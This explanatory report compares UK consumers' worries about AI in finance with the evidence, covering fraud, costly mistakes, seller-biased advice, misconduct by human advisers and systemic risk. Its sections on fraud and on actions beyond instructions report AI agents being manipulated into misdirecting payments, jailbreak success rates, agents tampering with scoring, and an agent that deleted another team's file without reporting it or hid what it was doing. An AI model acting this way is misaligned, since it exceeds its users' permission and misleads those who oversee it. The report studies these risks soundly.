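More than 60% of people in the survey were highly concerned about fraud, hacking and misuse of their data. Fraud is common. The trade body UK Finance reported that criminals stole £1.17 billion through payment fraud and scams in 2024, in about 3.3 million cases, or roughly £350 per case and £21 for every adult in the UK. Customers lose less than this because banks refund most unauthorised payments.

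These totals do not show how much criminals stole with the help of AI, or how much people lost by using an AI service themselves. A criminal can use AI to imitate a relative's voice in a call to someone who has never used a chatbot, so refusing to use AI gives no protection against that kind of scam. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists fraud and cyber security among the risks that AI could amplify.

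Giving an AI agent access to an account creates a separate risk, because criminals can try to deceive the agent instead of the customer. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, in which agents bought from other agents. Dishonest sellers could manipulate some models into directing every payment to them, while at least one model resisted. Newer models have replaced the ones tested.

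Current AI models still differ widely in how well they resist attempts to make them break their safety rules. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people make such attempts. In its November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. If every attempt on a given model had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 6% of the time against the most resistant model and about 91% of the time against the least resistant.

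These attempts did not involve bank accounts, and a separate account or spending limit would reduce the harm from a successful one. Concern about fraud is reasonable, but the size of the risk for customers' own agents is unknown. Misuse of data is even harder to measure, because a company can use someone's financial records without causing a loss the person can see.

### Costly mistakes

Mistakes matter only if people act on them. A customer's expected loss from a chatbot's answer is

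$$\text{expected loss} = \text{chance of a mistake} \times \text{chance of missing it} \times \text{cost}$$

Most people in the FCA's survey who used AI to choose a financial product said they compared its advice with other information, so their losses may be much smaller than chatbots' error rates suggest. For example, if one answer in ten contained a mistake that would cost £200, a user who checked nothing would lose an average of £20 per answer, while one who caught three-quarters of the mistakes would lose £5.

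When an AI agent acts alone, people lose the chance to catch a mistake before it costs money. Their worries match this risk fairly well, since they cared more about avoiding mistakes when AI acted without permission.

The worry is less justified for robo-advisors, because Vanguard's clients were on average much better diversified after joining. Someone equally worried about a robo-advisor and an agent that picks individual shares is probably too worried about the first, too relaxed about the second, or both.

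The survey's wording doesn't distinguish between these cases. Evidence on losses is also poor, because Which? checked the accuracy of chatbots' answers but didn't track what the mistakes cost users.

### Advice that favours the seller

Almost two-thirds of people worried that AI would recommend products that benefit companies rather than customers. Human advisers may have the same conflict of interest, since some earn commission on the funds they sell.

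*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) tests whether commissions explain bad advice by looking at how advisers invested their own money. Its data cover 3,276 advisers with personal accounts and 488,263 clients at two Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013. If advisers recommended expensive funds only to earn commission, they should have bought cheaper ones for themselves.

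Advisers bought much the same funds for themselves as for their clients. The advisers' own funds cost an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for their clients' funds. Both groups traded often, bought funds that had recently done well and diversified too little. After costs and an adjustment for risk, both earned about 3% a year less than they could have from passive investments. For the median client, who had C$23,500, that is about C$700 a year.

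Advisers seem to have bought these funds because they believed in their own bad advice, not to convince clients that it was sincere. Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser showed it to them, and advisers continued to invest in the same way after they left the industry. Linnainmaa and colleagues also found that the average adviser would have earned more by copying the clients' portfolios.

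Conflicts of interest may still matter more elsewhere. The Canadian advisers had no legal duty to put clients' interests first, and the researchers caution that advisers in other countries and firms may behave differently. The UK banned commissions on investment advice in 2013, so British advice may be cheaper, but a ban does not correct an adviser's mistaken belief that expensive funds perform better.

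A biased AI system could therefore be a serious problem and still be no worse than a human. For example, GPT-5.2 generally recommended diversified share funds, which is better advice than many of the Canadian clients received.

There is less evidence on how often AI steers customers towards its owner's products, but some firms have done this with simpler software. In 2022, Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges about its robo-advisor, without admitting or denying them. The SEC found that the service kept part of clients' money in cash, which earned Schwab income, and that Schwab had not told clients this would lower their returns under most market conditions.

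A chatbot could steer people less visibly. In the experiment with two index funds, people followed a chatbot about as much whether or not they read that it came from a bank that would profit from their choice. In its submission to the Mills Review, Which? warned of "exploitative personalisation". This could mean using what an AI system knows about a customer to sell them something unsuitable.

A customer's own AI agent can also make choices that suit sellers. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI models shop on a simulated website. A product's position on the page affected how often the models bought it, and some sellers could win more sales by rewording their descriptions. The models' preferences often differed, so a seller could not rely on one layout to attract them all. The study doesn't show how much customers lose from this influence, and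 people also respond to a product's position.

### How common misconduct is among human advisers

Some human advisers do cheat their clients. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers all 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which included criminal and regulatory offences and customer disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

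The rate of misconduct among advisers in a single year was only about 1%, lower than the share with any offence on their record. The median payment to settle a dispute was $40,000, so the loss could be severe for the client.

About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterward, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was more common in places where more people were elderly and fewer were well educated, which suggests that some firms may target customers who are less likely to spot it.

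In *Flawed Report Overstates Advisor Misconduct*, the securities industry's trade body, SIFMA, called the 7% figure misleading. It objected that the researchers counted settled complaints as misconduct, although a firm might settle for other reasons, such as to avoid legal costs. The researchers found similar patterns when they counted only clear cases of dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised trading. Their measure leaves out any misconduct that clients never noticed or reported.

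Newer data are similar. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2024), in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers*, report that about one in 15 advisers has a serious misconduct record, or one in six at certain firms and in certain regions. ThinkAdvisor's *Naming and shaming discourages advisor misconduct* (2025) reports that at a quarter of firms with at least 100 advisers, fewer than 2% of advisers had a misconduct record. At the worst 1% of firms, the share was 36%.

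These differences may stay large partly because advisers move between firms. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) reports that honest advisers are more likely to leave a firm when misconduct rises and tend to join firms that tolerate less of it.

Publicity seems to have helped a little. After the researchers named the 20 firms with the highest rates in 2016, the share of those firms' advisers who had a record fell by 1.3 percentage points, from about 12%. The share stayed the same at the next 20 firms, which the researchers had not named.

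Bad advisers are harder to remove because they can move to another part of the industry. When FINRA proposed tougher rules for high-risk brokers in 2018 and 2019, thousands left its supervision. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) found that 98% of those who left now hold registrations to sell insurance. Brokers with a record of misconduct also continued to offend at higher rates after moving to insurance. A client wary of AI may therefore struggle to judge whether a human adviser is safer.

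Misconduct seems to cost clients much less overall than expensive funds do, though it is more shocking. In the 2005–2015 data, settlements came to almost $500 million a year, while advisers helped manage over $30 trillion. That is about $1.70 a year for every $100,000 invested. The Canadian clients fell 3% a year behind passive investments, which amounts to $3,000 a year on the same sum.

The comparison is rough because it combines two countries and counts only misconduct that led to a settlement. But even if the true cost of misconduct were 100 times higher, it would be only $170. From Slovic's work, we would expect a rare betrayal to attract more attention than a larger, routine cost, as it does here.

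### Actions beyond instructions

In the FCA's survey, 59% of people were highly concerned about losing control of their money. Part of this risk is that an AI agent will do something the customer did not ask for or approve.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. A model counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

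OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates also varied widely among Google's own models, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

None of these tasks were financial, so the results do not show how often an agent would misuse a customer's money. A comparable failure might be an agent that needs to raise £500 for a bill and sells shares the customer had meant to keep. But the results do show that a general attitude to "AI" is a poor guide to a particular agent, because someone equally and moderately worried about every model would be much too worried about some or much too trusting of others.

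Knowing an app's name may not help a customer judge the risk, because the company behind the app can change the model. Faisal reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models run Robinhood's in-app agents. A customer would still need results for the exact model on financial tasks.

Agents have also exceeded their instructions outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against what their users wanted. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide or disguise what it was doing.

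*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a larger collection from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 user reports. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as causing no damage or a loss the user could recover from, 17% as having a real cost to fix, and 3% as severe. The reports are unverified, and many come from sites popular with software developers, so they may be weak evidence of how agents handle money.

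Neither collection shows how likely an incident is, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The 121 severe reports would mean a rate of about 1 in 8,000 if they came from a million tasks, but about 1 in 8 million if they came from a billion. Many users also never report what went wrong. People are right to think that agents can exceed their instructions, but the evidence can't show whether the 59% who are highly concerned about this are too many or too few.

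### When many systems fail together

People in the survey worried mostly about harm to individual customers. Mills argues that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risk shifts from harm within a single firm towards harm across the whole system.

Suppose a million customers each use an agent with a 1% chance a year of making a serious error. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 customers will lose money each year, and the total will rarely be far from that, so firms can plan for it and pay compensation. If all the agents use the same model and fail together, each year there is a 99% chance that nobody loses money and a 1% chance that a million people do. Each customer's risk is the same in both cases, but in the second a firm might not have enough money to compensate everyone.

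Even agents that make no errors could do harm by trading alike, as some members of the US House feared. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that if many firms rely on similar models or data, they may take similar positions and make a shock worse. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that agents' speed and interactions could increase such risks.

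These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence so far that customers' agents have caused such losses. Robinhood's agent accounts hold only about $250 million. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked much of the data they needed. The lack of recorded losses is therefore only weakly reassuring.

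Dependence on a few suppliers is easier to measure. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three most frequently named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of the times firms named a model supplier. The top three cloud computing suppliers accounted for 73% in their category. If one of these suppliers had an outage or released a faulty update, customers of many banks could have problems on the same day, including people who use several banks to spread their risk.

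A related worry, the power of a few large companies over people's finances, ranked third in the FCA's survey, at 65%. But people can worry about a company's power without thinking about what would happen if its systems stopped working, so this result may not show awareness of the second risk.

### The cost of going without advice

The FCA's list of worries also left out the downsides of not using AI. Only about 9% of UK adults received regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024, according to the FCA's *Financial Lives* survey. For most of the others, the realistic alternative to AI may be no professional advice.

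Someone who keeps £10,000 in cash for 20 years, earning 1% a year after inflation, ends up with about £12,200. In a cheap, diversified fund that earns 4%, the same money would grow to about £21,900. The £9,700 difference is larger than most losses people fear from a chatbot, but it never appears on a statement. The 4% return is an assumption, and shares could do much worse.

Poor advice could remove the benefit. An investor who would have earned 4% but fell 3 percentage points behind, as the Canadian clients did, would finish with about the same £12,200 as the person who stayed in cash, after taking much more risk. Going without advice is therefore costly only compared with cheap, reasonably good advice.

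Some people are also right to leave their money in cash, for example because they will need it soon or should pay off a debt first. The FCA thinks AI could help close gaps in advice. But the people who most need help may not use it, since older people and those on low incomes were the least willing to use it.

### How the worries compare with the evidence

In the table, "roughly matched" means that the evidence supports serious concern, not that the percentage of worried people is exactly right. The table gives more than one verdict where the answer depends on the type of system.

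| Worry (share highly concerned) | Measured risk | Quality of evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and hacking (62–63%) | £1.17 billion stolen in the UK in 2024; losses through customers' own AI unknown | Good for fraud overall, poor for AI | Roughly matched for fraud in general; unknown for AI agents |
| Misuse of data (68%) | No reliable measure of how often it happens or what it costs | Poor | Unknown |
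| No protection if something goes wrong (67%) | Users of general-purpose chatbots cannot take bad advice to the ombudsman | Good | Roughly matched overall; understated among those who think they are protected |
| Costly mistakes (62%) | Frequent errors by chatbots; better-diversified portfolios with robo-advisors | Good on accuracy and portfolios, poor on losses from errors | Roughly matched for chatbots; overstated for robo-advisors |
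| Products that favour the seller (63%) | Proven cases with software; human advice can cost clients about 3% a year | Good for humans, limited for AI | Roughly matched, but not shown to be worse than with humans |
| Losing control of money (59%) | Models cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of test runs, none of them financial | Good on differences between models, none on financial losses | Unknown |
| Bias (42%) | Black and Latino borrowers in the US paid over $450 million a year extra on mortgages, with human and automated lenders | Good for US lending, limited elsewhere | Understated for lending |
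| Power of a few large companies (65%) | Three suppliers account for 44% of the AI model suppliers that UK firms named | Good on dependence, poor on likely losses | Roughly matched |
| Many systems trading alike (not asked) | Plausible, with few recorded losses | Poor | Unknown |
| Going without advice (not asked) | Could cost a long-term saver thousands of pounds | Good on how few people get advice, limited on whether AI would help | Probably understated |
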